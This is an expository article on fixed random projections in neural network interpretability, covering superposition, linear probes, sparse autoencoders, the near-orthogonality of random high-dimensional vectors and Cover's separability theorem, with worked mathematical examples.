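# Fixed random projections for separating features in neural network activations

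## Features, activations and what it means to separate them

A fixed random projection is a neural network layer whose weights are randomly generated and never change, even if training adjusts the layers around it. In the early 2000s, under the name reservoir computing, researchers sent signals through large random nonlinear networks and trained only what came after. Such layers also interest interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes from the numbers inside it. Activations that look mixed together can become easy to sort by some property after passing through random weights, even though those weights hold no information about that property.

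### Activations and features

A network processes an input layer by layer. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result (the bias) and then usually applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, and each entry belongs to one neuron. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the activation vector that passes from layer to layer has 2,304 entries.

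A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three candidates and leaned towards one without insisting on it. Their working model, which most later research shares, treats a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors:

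$$a(x) = f_1(x)\,\phi_1 + f_2(x)\,\phi_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,\phi_m$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $f_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ (often just 0 or 1), and $\phi_k$ is its direction. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, but only the map from feature values to the activation vector is linear.

### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, so two neurons can hold two features without any overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out what happens with three. Draw three arrows of length one from the origin, at 120° to each other, and let each active feature add its arrow to the activation vector. To read feature 1 back, take the dot product of the activation vector with $\phi_1$, which measures how far the vector extends along that arrow. Any two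 of the arrows have a dot product of −½, so the reading is

$$\phi_1 \cdot a = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$$

The two unwanted terms are interference: error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it.

| Active features | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
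| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, applying a ReLU to the readings removes all the interference, because the unwanted values are negative. With two active, both appear at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together.

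Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap a little. The superposition hypothesis holds that trained networks store features this way, so that a network behaves like a noisy, compressed copy of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles, but when they were sparse, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks. Real networks do have a large advantage in that random directions in hundreds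 or thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps can be far smaller than ½.

The hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but these neurons alone are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and rotate both features by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but only because of the choice of coordinates. The feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

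### What a linear probe can read

To test whether activations carry a feature, researchers usually train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the feature from the activation vector without changing the network. Coil and Cheney, in *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?*, trace the method to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Coil and Cheney fit their own probe by least squares and use its classification accuracy to measure linear separability. For continuous properties, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the prediction explains.

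"Linearly readable" can mean two rather different things, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give each an exact definition for features that are either 0 or 1. A feature $f$ has a *weak linear representation* in the activations if some direction $r$ satisfies

$$r \cdot a(x_1) < r \cdot a(x_2) \quad \text{whenever } f(x_1)=0 \text{ and } f(x_2)=1$$

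In other words, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) divides the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it. Linearly separable means the same. A feature has an *ε-linear representation* if some read-off vector $r$ satisfies

$$|\,r \cdot a(x) - f(x)\,| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $r$ may include a constant term. The read-off then has to land close to the true value on every single input, and falling on the correct side of a boundary is not enough.

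For any ε up to ½, the second condition implies the first, because all readings lie below ε when the feature is absent and above 1 − ε when it is present. The first does not imply the second, as the three arrows show. If at most two features are active at once, readings along $\phi_1$ are ½ or 1 when feature 1 is present and 0, −½ or −1 when it is absent, so any threshold between 0 and ½ sorts every input correctly. But the best linear read-off, two thirds of the reading plus one third, still misses the true value by ⅓ on some of these inputs.

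The difference between weak and ε-linear representation matters when a later layer has to use the feature. If two features have ε-linear representations, a neuron that adds their read-offs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU outputs a value within 2ε of their logical AND, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Weak representation doesn't guarantee this. The margin between inputs with and without the feature can be arbitrarily thin compared with the spread within each group, and Hänni and colleagues prove that for some pairs of weakly represented features, no linear probe can find the AND, whatever ReLU layer is added before it. A probe may therefore reach perfect accuracy on a feature that the rest of the network could hardly use.

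A linear probe can also fail to recover a feature that the activations contain. Shi and colleagues store two sparse features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If the features occur independently and equally often, the best linear prediction of either one from $h$ accounts for exactly half of its variance, however rare they are. Applying one ReLU to $h$ and another to $-h$ raises this to about 99% when each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Random weights would work just as well in this case. After multiplying $h$ by ten random numbers and applying a ReLU to each product, a linear probe can recover the features equally well unless all ten numbers have the same sign, which has about a 1 in 500 chance of happening with symmetric random weights.

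*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations contain the features as a linear sum, from linear accessibility, where a linear map can also recover them. Linear accessibility requires far more neurons. For inputs with $k$ active features out of $m$, a nonlinear decoder can recover the features from a number of neurons proportional to $k \log(m/k)$, whereas a single linear map that has to work for every combination needs nearly $k^2$.

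### Separating and disentangling

Separating a feature means making it readable by a linear probe. Disentangling features also requires giving each one its own coordinate or direction, which changes little when other features change. The literature does not use the two words consistently. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021), for instance, says that a random network "disentangles" two sets of points when it makes them linearly separable, which meets only the definition of separating. According to *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines think about representation, researchers apply "disentanglement" to different things and have yet to settle how it would improve performance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes the older disentanglement literature as generally assuming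 no more features than dimensions, whereas superposition involves more features than dimensions.

A network can separate features without disentangling them, as a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* shows. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed random points in a square, each described by two numbers, through frozen random layers. Once the last layer had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. But a linear regression predicting the units from the two numbers explained only about a fifth of the layer's variance. The rest came from nonlinear combinations of the two numbers, which the probe could average out. In a network of the same shape, trained to report the two numbers with a strong penalty on large weights, the same regression explained 99% of the variance. Both networks separate the two numbers, but the layer's main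 directions line up with them only in the trained network.

Disentangled activations do not guarantee separate control either. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that features that looked well isolated by correlational measures often did not affect the model's output independently when used to steer it.

For features in superposition, the standard tool for disentangling is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a wide network with one hidden layer, and researchers train it to rebuild activation vectors with few hidden units active at once. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it has two halves:

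$$z = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} a + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $a$ into a longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents. It uses a function σ, such as ReLU, that sets most entries to zero. The decoder adds up one direction per latent, weighted by how active the latent is, to give the reconstruction $\hat a$. Training minimises the squared error between $a$ and $\hat a$ plus, in the basic version, a penalty on the total size of $z$. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 for every entry of the activation vector.

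An ideal SAE for the three arrows needs only three latents, with the arrows as the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder. When a single feature is active, exactly one latent is positive and the reconstruction is exact. With real activations, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Training optimizes only for accurate and sparse reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the resulting latents match the network's own features. Experiments with partly frozen autoencoders have cast some doubt on whether they do.

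### Four ways randomness enters

Random weights turn up in this research in four arrangements.

- A random linear map or rotation of the activations. Elhage and colleagues note that one can multiply word embeddings by a random invertible matrix, multiply the following weights by its inverse, and get a network that computes exactly the same thing in entirely different coordinates.
- A frozen random layer with a trained readout. The readout can be a single linear probe or a stack of further layers; Coil and Cheney place each frozen layer between two trained ones.
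- A sparse autoencoder with a frozen random part. Korznikov and colleagues fix the encoder or the decoder at random values and train the rest, to see how much of an autoencoder's score depends on what it learns.
- A wholly untrained network as a comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, train the same kind of autoencoder on language models from the open Pythia family and on copies of them with random weights.

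A random linear map cannot make a feature newly readable by a linear probe, because any linear probe on the transformed activations is equivalent to a linear probe on the original ones. If the map lowers the dimension, it can only lose information. Any improvement a random layer gives a linear probe must therefore come from the layer's nonlinearity.

When a feature becomes readable after a random layer, the cause could be the network, the data or the random layer itself. Training may have stored the feature in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, like the two features that share one number, and the random layer only makes it easier to read. If so, the cause is the network, and the same layer should help much less on the activations of an untrained copy.

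A second possible explanation is that the data are already sparse. Language is full of rare, distinct words and topics, and an untrained network may pass that structure along. Heap and colleagues illustrate this by projecting three sparse features into two dimensions and passing them through a small random network. The outputs still look like three features in superposition, if anything more clearly than the inputs do. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve such structure or add to it.

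Alternatively, the random layer itself may make the property readable. Kutluozen and colleagues derive from the classical theory of random features that a wide enough random layer makes a very broad class of properties of its input linearly readable, whether or not earlier layers learned them. A frozen random layer with a trained readout is in effect a nonlinear probe, so the objection in *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* applies to it. Success may show only that the probe can compute the property from other things the model represents.

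## Why random directions in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal

The three arrows in the plane had dot products of −½, and no other arrangement in a plane brings all three pairs closer to orthogonal. Two random arrows in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative. This difference makes superposition practical in large networks.

### The cosine of two random vectors

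Take two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one in $n$ dimensions, drawn independently, with every direction equally likely. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Since no direction is special, one can turn the coordinate system until $v$ lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then just $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry all have the same average, so

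$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u\cdot v]=\mathbb{E}[u_1^2]=\frac1n$$

The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.1 for $n = 100$ and 1/48, or about 0.02, for $n = 2{,}304$. The latter corresponds to an angle within about 1.2° of a right angle. Simulations give similar results. In *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), 99.9% of the cosines between random vectors in 8,129 dimensions fall within ±0.036, as the formula predicts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average angle of 88.7° between random low-dimensional subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions. Both papers use these figures as a baseline for directions found in real models.

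Large cosines are extremely rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that

$$P\big(|u\cdot v|\ge t\big)\le 2\,e^{-nt^2/2}$$

The proof starts from the average of $(u\cdot v)^{2r}$, which is $1\cdot3\cdots(2r-1)$ divided by $n(n+2)\cdots(n+2r-2)$. Replacing that denominator with the smaller $n^r$ gives the corresponding average for a normal distribution with variance $1/n$, so the cosine's even moments are no larger than that distribution's. The average of $e^{\lambda u\cdot v}$ is therefore at most $e^{\lambda^2/2n}$. Setting $\lambda = nt$ and applying Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity exceeds $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$, gives the bound. In 2,304 dimensions, at most one in 50,000 pairs has a cosine beyond ±0.1, compared with about a third of pairs in 100 dimensions.

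To go from one pair to many vectors, add up the probabilities of failure. Among $m$ vectors there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than $t$ is below $m^2e^{-nt^2/2}$. This stays under a chosen $\delta$ as long as

$$m\le\sqrt{\delta}\;e^{nt^2/4}$$

Garg and colleagues give the same argument for vectors whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt n$. The number of vectors that fit within a fixed overlap therefore grows exponentially with the dimension. The exponent is also proportional to the square of the allowed overlap, so the exponential factor can be small even in many dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, it is about 10 billion for an overlap of 0.2 but only about 320 for an overlap of 0.1, which is fewer than the 2,304 exactly perpendicular axes the space already has.

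Solving the formula for the overlap gives an estimate of the largest overlap between any two vectors. In the informal note *Random Superposition*, Edmonds (2024) puts this at about $\sqrt{4\ln m/n}$ for $m$ random vectors in $n$ dimensions. For 73,728 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, this comes to 0.14. The estimate is slightly high, because the chance that any of the 2.7 billion pairs exceeds it is about one in twenty.

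On average, even carefully arranged vectors overlap almost as much as random ones. Under the Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues cite, $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. Here the bound is 0.0205, and random vectors have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.0208. A careful arrangement could do much better only by reducing the largest overlaps, which occur in few pairs.

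### When many features are active

A space can hold a huge set of nearly orthogonal directions and still be hard to read when many are in use at once, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) warns. Suppose $k$ features are active, each with value 1, along independent random directions. Reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

$$\phi_i\cdot a=f_i+\sum_{j\text{ active},\,j\ne i}\phi_i\cdot\phi_j$$

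Each term of the sum has mean 0 and variance $1/n$, and the terms are uncorrelated, so the variances add. If feature $i$ is itself active, $k-1$ others interfere with it, and the typical interference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}$$

If the feature being read is absent, all $k$ active features interfere, and the typical size of the interference is $\sqrt{k/n}$. If it is one of 20 active features, the interference is about 0.44 in 100 dimensions and 0.09 in 2,304, compared with a signal of 1. The last two rows of the table use a normal approximation for the interference.

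| 73,728 features, 20 active | $n = 100$ | $n = 2{,}304$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine of two directions | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Estimated largest cosine | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Typical interference on an active feature | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Chance that an absent feature reads above ½ | 13% | 4 in 100 million |
| Absent features above ½, per input | about 9,700 | about 0.003 |

With a cut-off of ½, the read-off in 100 dimensions detects 17 or 18 of the 20 active features but also produces about 9,700 false alarms. In 2,304 dimensions, only about three inputs in a thousand produce any false alarms. The 100-dimensional space works if only one feature is active at a time, but two active features produce about ten false alarms per input.

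Vompa tested this kind of estimate in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and 64 to 512 dimensions. Over 40,000 trials per setting, the normal approximation was close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare. Features in real networks may be harder to separate. When strengths differ, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by $n$, so in 2,304 dimensions, a feature of strength 0.2 beside 19 features of strength 1 has a signal only about twice the standard deviation of the interference. Rescaling the whole activation vector doesn't help, because it scales the signal and interference equally. Real feature directions are also not independent. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and their overlaps then add up systematically, which can make the reading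 more or less accurate.

### What a random linear map preserves

All of this concerns directions drawn independently of one another. Applying a random projection to directions that already exist is a different operation, and it doesn't make them nearly orthogonal. The relevant result is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. For any $N$ points and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a suitably scaled random matrix $R$ with a number of rows proportional to $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ satisfies, with high probability,

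$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2\le\|Rx-Ry\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for every pair of points $x$ and $y$. The original dimension does not appear in the condition. The proof has the same two steps as before. If $R$ has $q$ rows of independent normal entries with variance $1/q$, then $\|Rz\|^2$ is an average of $q$ independent squares, each with mean $\|z\|^2$, so it rarely strays far from $\|z\|^2$. Adding the small failure probabilities over all pairs gives the lemma. Wójcik (2018), in *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks*, uses random projection as the first layer of a deep network, to shrink sparse inputs with millions of entries to a size on which training is feasible.

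Distances determine dot products, so the map roughly keeps angles too. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.8, their cosine after a random normal projection to 2,304 dimensions is 0.80, give or take 0.01. Even in 100 dimensions, the spread is only about 0.04. Correlated features therefore stay correlated, and random linear layers are unlikely to undo superposition already present in their input.

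A linear map cannot make inseparable classes linearly separable. Suppose one class contains the points (0,0) and (1,1), and the other contains (0,1) and (1,0). Both pairs have the midpoint (½,½), so a flat boundary between the classes would need to have this point on both sides, which is impossible. Linear maps send midpoints to midpoints, so the two pairs still share a midpoint after the map, however many dimensions it adds. Only a nonlinearity, such as the ReLU in a random layer, can give the two pairs different midpoints.

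### Recovering features that a linear read-off misses

When interference makes a single reading unreliable, a decoder given the feature directions (the dictionary) can often remove it. Matching pursuit, one of the methods that Vompa reviews, reads all features, subtracts the strongest one's contribution from the activation vector and reads the remainder again. Each correct pick removes that feature's interference, so weaker features become detectable. Another method, $\ell_1$-minimisation, chooses the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activation vector exactly.

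The $k\log(m/k)$ figure given earlier for nonlinear decoders comes from compressed sensing, the theory of such recovery. With that many dimensions, up to a constant factor, $\ell_1$-minimisation is exact if the map from feature values to activations roughly preserves the length of every list with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. This condition is related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property, and random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability. It ensures that two different lists with at most $k$ non-zero entries never give the same activation vector. If they did, their difference would map to zero despite having positive length and at most $2k$ non-zero entries, which the condition rules out.

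The number of dimensions a purely linear read-off needs depends on what counts as success. Garg and colleagues' figure of nearly $k^2$ covers the worst case, in which overlaps don't cancel. Edmonds bounds the interference by $k$ times the largest overlap. For $k = 20$ and a largest overlap of 0.14, that bound is 2.8, while the typical interference is 0.09. To keep the error below ½ on every input, Garg and colleagues' random construction needs all overlaps below 1/40. With 73,728 features, their formula gives about 74,000 dimensions for even odds of success. That is more dimensions than features, so the guarantee is useless at this scale.

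Vompa relaxes the requirement. For a fixed set of active features and random directions, the read-off is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on all $m$ features with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

For 20 active features out of 73,728, an error of ½ and a 90% chance of success, this comes to 2,273 dimensions, just under the width of Gemma-2-2B. The requirement now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. But some combinations will fail, and an adversary or an unusual text might produce them.

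Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading does not remove the worst-case requirement. Garg and colleagues show that a threshold on the output of an increasing function is equivalent to a threshold on the linear reading underneath. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has this form, and Vompa tested whether repeated corrections would improve it. On activations from the image model CLIP, matching pursuit raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, reconstructions from a one-step autoencoder raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) by 0.10, while those from matching pursuit raised it by 0.04. Vompa's own iterative method did well on CLIP, but with 16 rounds of correction it raised Qwen's loss by 0.13, more than the one-step version. The suggested reason is that a few features in the language model are far stronger than the rest,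 which favours removing them one at a time. The guarantees of compressed sensing do not carry over directly to these autoencoders, because they assume a known dictionary and the autoencoders have to learn theirs.

### Near-orthogonality as evidence

Independent directions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so small cosines between concepts in a language model are weak evidence that training arranged them that way. Features can also be readable without being orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions all point almost the same way, by adding one long shared vector to each, and still read them accurately with probes that are nearly perpendicular to that vector. Accurate reading depends on each probe being nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features.

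A dispute over one well-known result shows how easily the default can pass for a discovery. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the output vectors of Gemma-2B, a model with 2,048 dimensions. It has one such vector $\gamma(y)$ for each of some 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compares them with its final activation vector to predict the next token. Park and colleagues first whitened the vectors:

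$$g(y)=\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This centres the cloud of vectors and rescales it until it has the same spread in every direction. Using WordNet, a database that sorts words into a hierarchy, they then estimated a vector $\ell$ for each of 593 noun categories. Their theory predicts, among other relations,

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}},\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\perp\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{mammal}}$$

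The reasoning is that pushing a text towards animals in general should not change the odds of mammals against birds. The paper also represents a set of sibling categories as a polytope, a many-dimensional version of shapes like the triangle and the tetrahedron, with one category at each corner. Measurements on Gemma matched both predictions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2025 blog post, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on material that should not show this structure. They tried emotions, including opposites such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated things each. One category began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. They also replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. The plots showed the same orthogonality and polytopes each time.

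Golechha and colleagues start their explanation with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal. In this example, a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". If each token vector has length one and a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then $\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{lant}}$ and $\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ are both ⅓. The blegg vector is therefore exactly orthogonal to the difference between lant and blegg, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, and with the sum this orthogonality fails.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors orthogonal, but Golechha and colleagues argue that it leaves most pairs nearly orthogonal, with cosines around $1/\sqrt{2048}$,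 or 0.02. The polytopes are even easier to explain, because a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form the corners of one. A new point almost never falls inside the shape that the others span.

Park, the original paper's first author, had already replied to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and added several. Park also pointed out that the critique's plot of emotions was made without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the random baseline, so the two are neither orthogonal nor opposite.

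When Park paired categories with random parents, the parent vector was no longer orthogonal to the difference between child and parent. This is expected, because the difference contains the parent vector itself. For independent vectors of equal length, the cosine is about −0.7, so high dimension alone produces the second relation above but not the first. Shuffling the output vectors among the words left the orthogonality intact. The shuffle destroys meaning but keeps every mammal word in the list of animal words, and as with the bleggs, that inclusion is enough to produce orthogonality. When Park then estimated parent and child from separate halves of the data, so that they no longer shared words, the real vectors stayed orthogonal but the shuffled ones did not.

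The split-data test is the best evidence in the exchange, but it supports a narrower claim than the plots suggested. The critique holds for the plots and the polytopes. A reader of the longer post pointed out that the axes of one plot came from the words it displayed, so it could hardly have looked different. But the critique does not explain why real categories pass the split-data test and shuffled ones fail. The published version of the paper by Park and colleagues has a related control that does not depend on angles. Words left out of the estimation still project close to 1 on their own category's vector, while random words project close to 0, and shuffling destroys the pattern. The first critic called the new shuffled controls much better, but remained concerned about steering, because if joy and sadness are not opposites in the geometry, reversing a direction does not move from one to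 the other.

Even a geometry that remains after such controls need not come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. From this they prove that the main directions of variation in simple word embeddings first split broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They confirm the pattern in word2vec, a much older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence alone, and in the output vectors of Gemma-2B. On their account, the hierarchy in the vectors is real, and its approximate orthogonality follows from the statistics of word pairs.

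## How a random nonlinear layer makes classes linearly separable

Exclusive-or is the smallest problem on which every linear classifier fails and a random nonlinear unit succeeds. The inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), which can stand for two features, each present (1) or absent (−1). One class contains the two points whose coordinates have the same sign, and the other contains the remaining two. As in the earlier example, both pairs have the same midpoint, here the origin, so no line separates the classes.

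Now add a third coordinate, the output of one ReLU unit with random weights and no bias:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z),\qquad z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(z+|z|)/2$, a linear readout of the three coordinates can recover $|z|$:

$$2h-w_1x_1-w_2x_2=|z|=\begin{cases}|w_1+w_2| & \text{if the signs agree}\\ |w_1-w_2| & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

The readout has a single value on each class, and any threshold between the two values separates the classes. The values coincide only if $(w_1+w_2)^2=(w_1-w_2)^2$, that is, if $4w_1w_2=0$. So the unit works whenever both its weights are nonzero. With $w_1=0.9$ and $w_2=-0.4$, for example:

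| Point | Signs | $z$ | $h$ | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | agree | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | differ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (−1, 1) | differ | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

The gap between the two values is twice the smaller absolute weight. With standard normal weights, the gap is below 0.2 in about 15% of draws, so separation is certain but may be fragile. The readout also needs the original inputs, because the unit alone outputs 0 for one point of each class and no classifier can tell those two points apart. A layer that passes on only the outputs of its random units therefore needs more than one unit. A second unit with the opposite weights would be enough, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=|z|$.

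### Cover's counting theorem

The random unit added a dimension, and a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts how many labellings become separable as dimensions increase. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already given the count and traced it to earlier authors. Take $N$ points in $D$ dimensions in general position, meaning that any $D$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the $2^N$ ways to divide them into two classes, a boundary through the origin can separate exactly

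$$C(N,D)=2\sum_{i=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

A boundary that may miss the origin has one more adjustable number, its threshold, which counts as an extra dimension.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds a new point to a separable labelling of $N$ points. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, shifting the boundary slightly can put the point in either class, so the labelling extends in two ways; otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so of the $C(N,D)$ labellings, $C(N,D-1)$ extend in two ways. Hence $C(N+1,D)=C(N,D)+C(N,D-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

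For the four points in the plane, $D=3$ with a threshold, and 14 of the 16 labelings are linearly separable. The other two are exclusive-or and its negation. Adding the random unit raises $D$ to 4, which makes all 16 separable if the points are in general position. Here that means both weights are nonzero, the same condition found above.

If the outputs of $D$ units are in general position, every labelling of $N$ points is linearly separable up to $N=D$, and exactly half are at $N=2D$. When $D$ is large, the separable fraction drops abruptly around $N=2D$. With 20,000 units, a random labelling of 39,000 points is almost certainly separable, and one of 41,000 almost certainly is not. Widening a layer therefore makes meaningless labels separable along with meaningful ones, so perfect training accuracy on a very wide random layer is no evidence that a property is real.

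The theorem also sets no minimum for the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest point, so separation may depend on differences small enough for noise to erase. It doesn't guarantee correct answers on new points either. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. If all separable labellings are equally likely, a new point is ambiguous with probability $C(N,D-1)/C(N,D)$. This is 96% for 2,000 training points in 1,000 dimensions, and still about a third with four training points per dimension. In practice, two things that Cover's calculation leaves out can help. Real classes tend to form clusters, and training tends to place the boundary midway between them.

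### Separating whole classes

Theorems about random layers make assumptions about the classes, which may be infinite and may wind around each other. Suppose two classes lie within distance $R$ of the origin in $n$ dimensions, and every point of one is at least $\delta$ from every point of the other. The layer has $D$ units and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, where the weights $W$ are random and the biases $b$ are drawn uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

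Each unit defines a hyperplane, $w\cdot x+b=0$. The unit's output is 0 on one side and grows with distance from the hyperplane on the other. Without biases, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, and doubling an input doubles every output. If the points $x$, $2x$ and $3x$ are in the data and $2x$ is in a different class from the other two, their outputs stay on a line in the same order, however wide the layer is, so no linear boundary can separate the classes. Random biases shift some hyperplanes into the spaces between the points. The range $\lambda$ of the biases has to be large enough for the hyperplanes to reach all the data, but if it is too large, many hyperplanes will be where there is no data.

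Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove that one such layer is enough. For $N$ points in total, they order the points by distance from the origin, farthest first, and look for a unit for each one that is positive there and zero at every later point of the other class. Such a unit exists. If $y$ is no farther out than $x$ and at least $\delta$ away from it, then

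$$x\cdot y\le\|x\|^2-\tfrac12\delta^2$$

so a hyperplane perpendicular to $x$ can cut $x$ off from all these points.

The readout weights are then set in reverse order, from the innermost point outwards, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. At any point, the units for opposite-class points farther out output zero, and the units for same-class points farther out can only push the readout toward the correct sign. The units for points farther in may push it toward the wrong sign, but their weights are already set, so a large enough weight on the point's own unit outweighs them.

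A random unit meets the condition for a given point with probability at least $p$. It follows that $\log(N/\eta)/p$ units meet all $N$ conditions with probability at least $1-\eta$, and surplus units do no harm because their readout weights can be zero. For weight vectors of length one and $\lambda=R$,

$$p=\frac{1}{8(n-1)}\left(\frac{\delta^2}{8R^2}\right)^{n}$$

With $R=1$, $\delta=\tfrac12$ and 100 points, a 95% chance of success takes about 62,000 units in two dimensions and $6\times10^{17}$ in ten. The guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with $N$, because each readout weight may have to outweigh all those set before it. In the two-dimensional case the margin is about $10^{-212}$, too small to be useful in practice.

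These are worst-case guarantees, and real layers can do far better. In *Separation Capacity of Randomly Initialized DNNs*, Cutuli, Miao and Zhu tested random networks on noisy concentric rings with alternating labels. For rings in the plane, with 33 or more units per layer, two random layers achieved complete separation more often than one. Three layers generally did worse than one or two.

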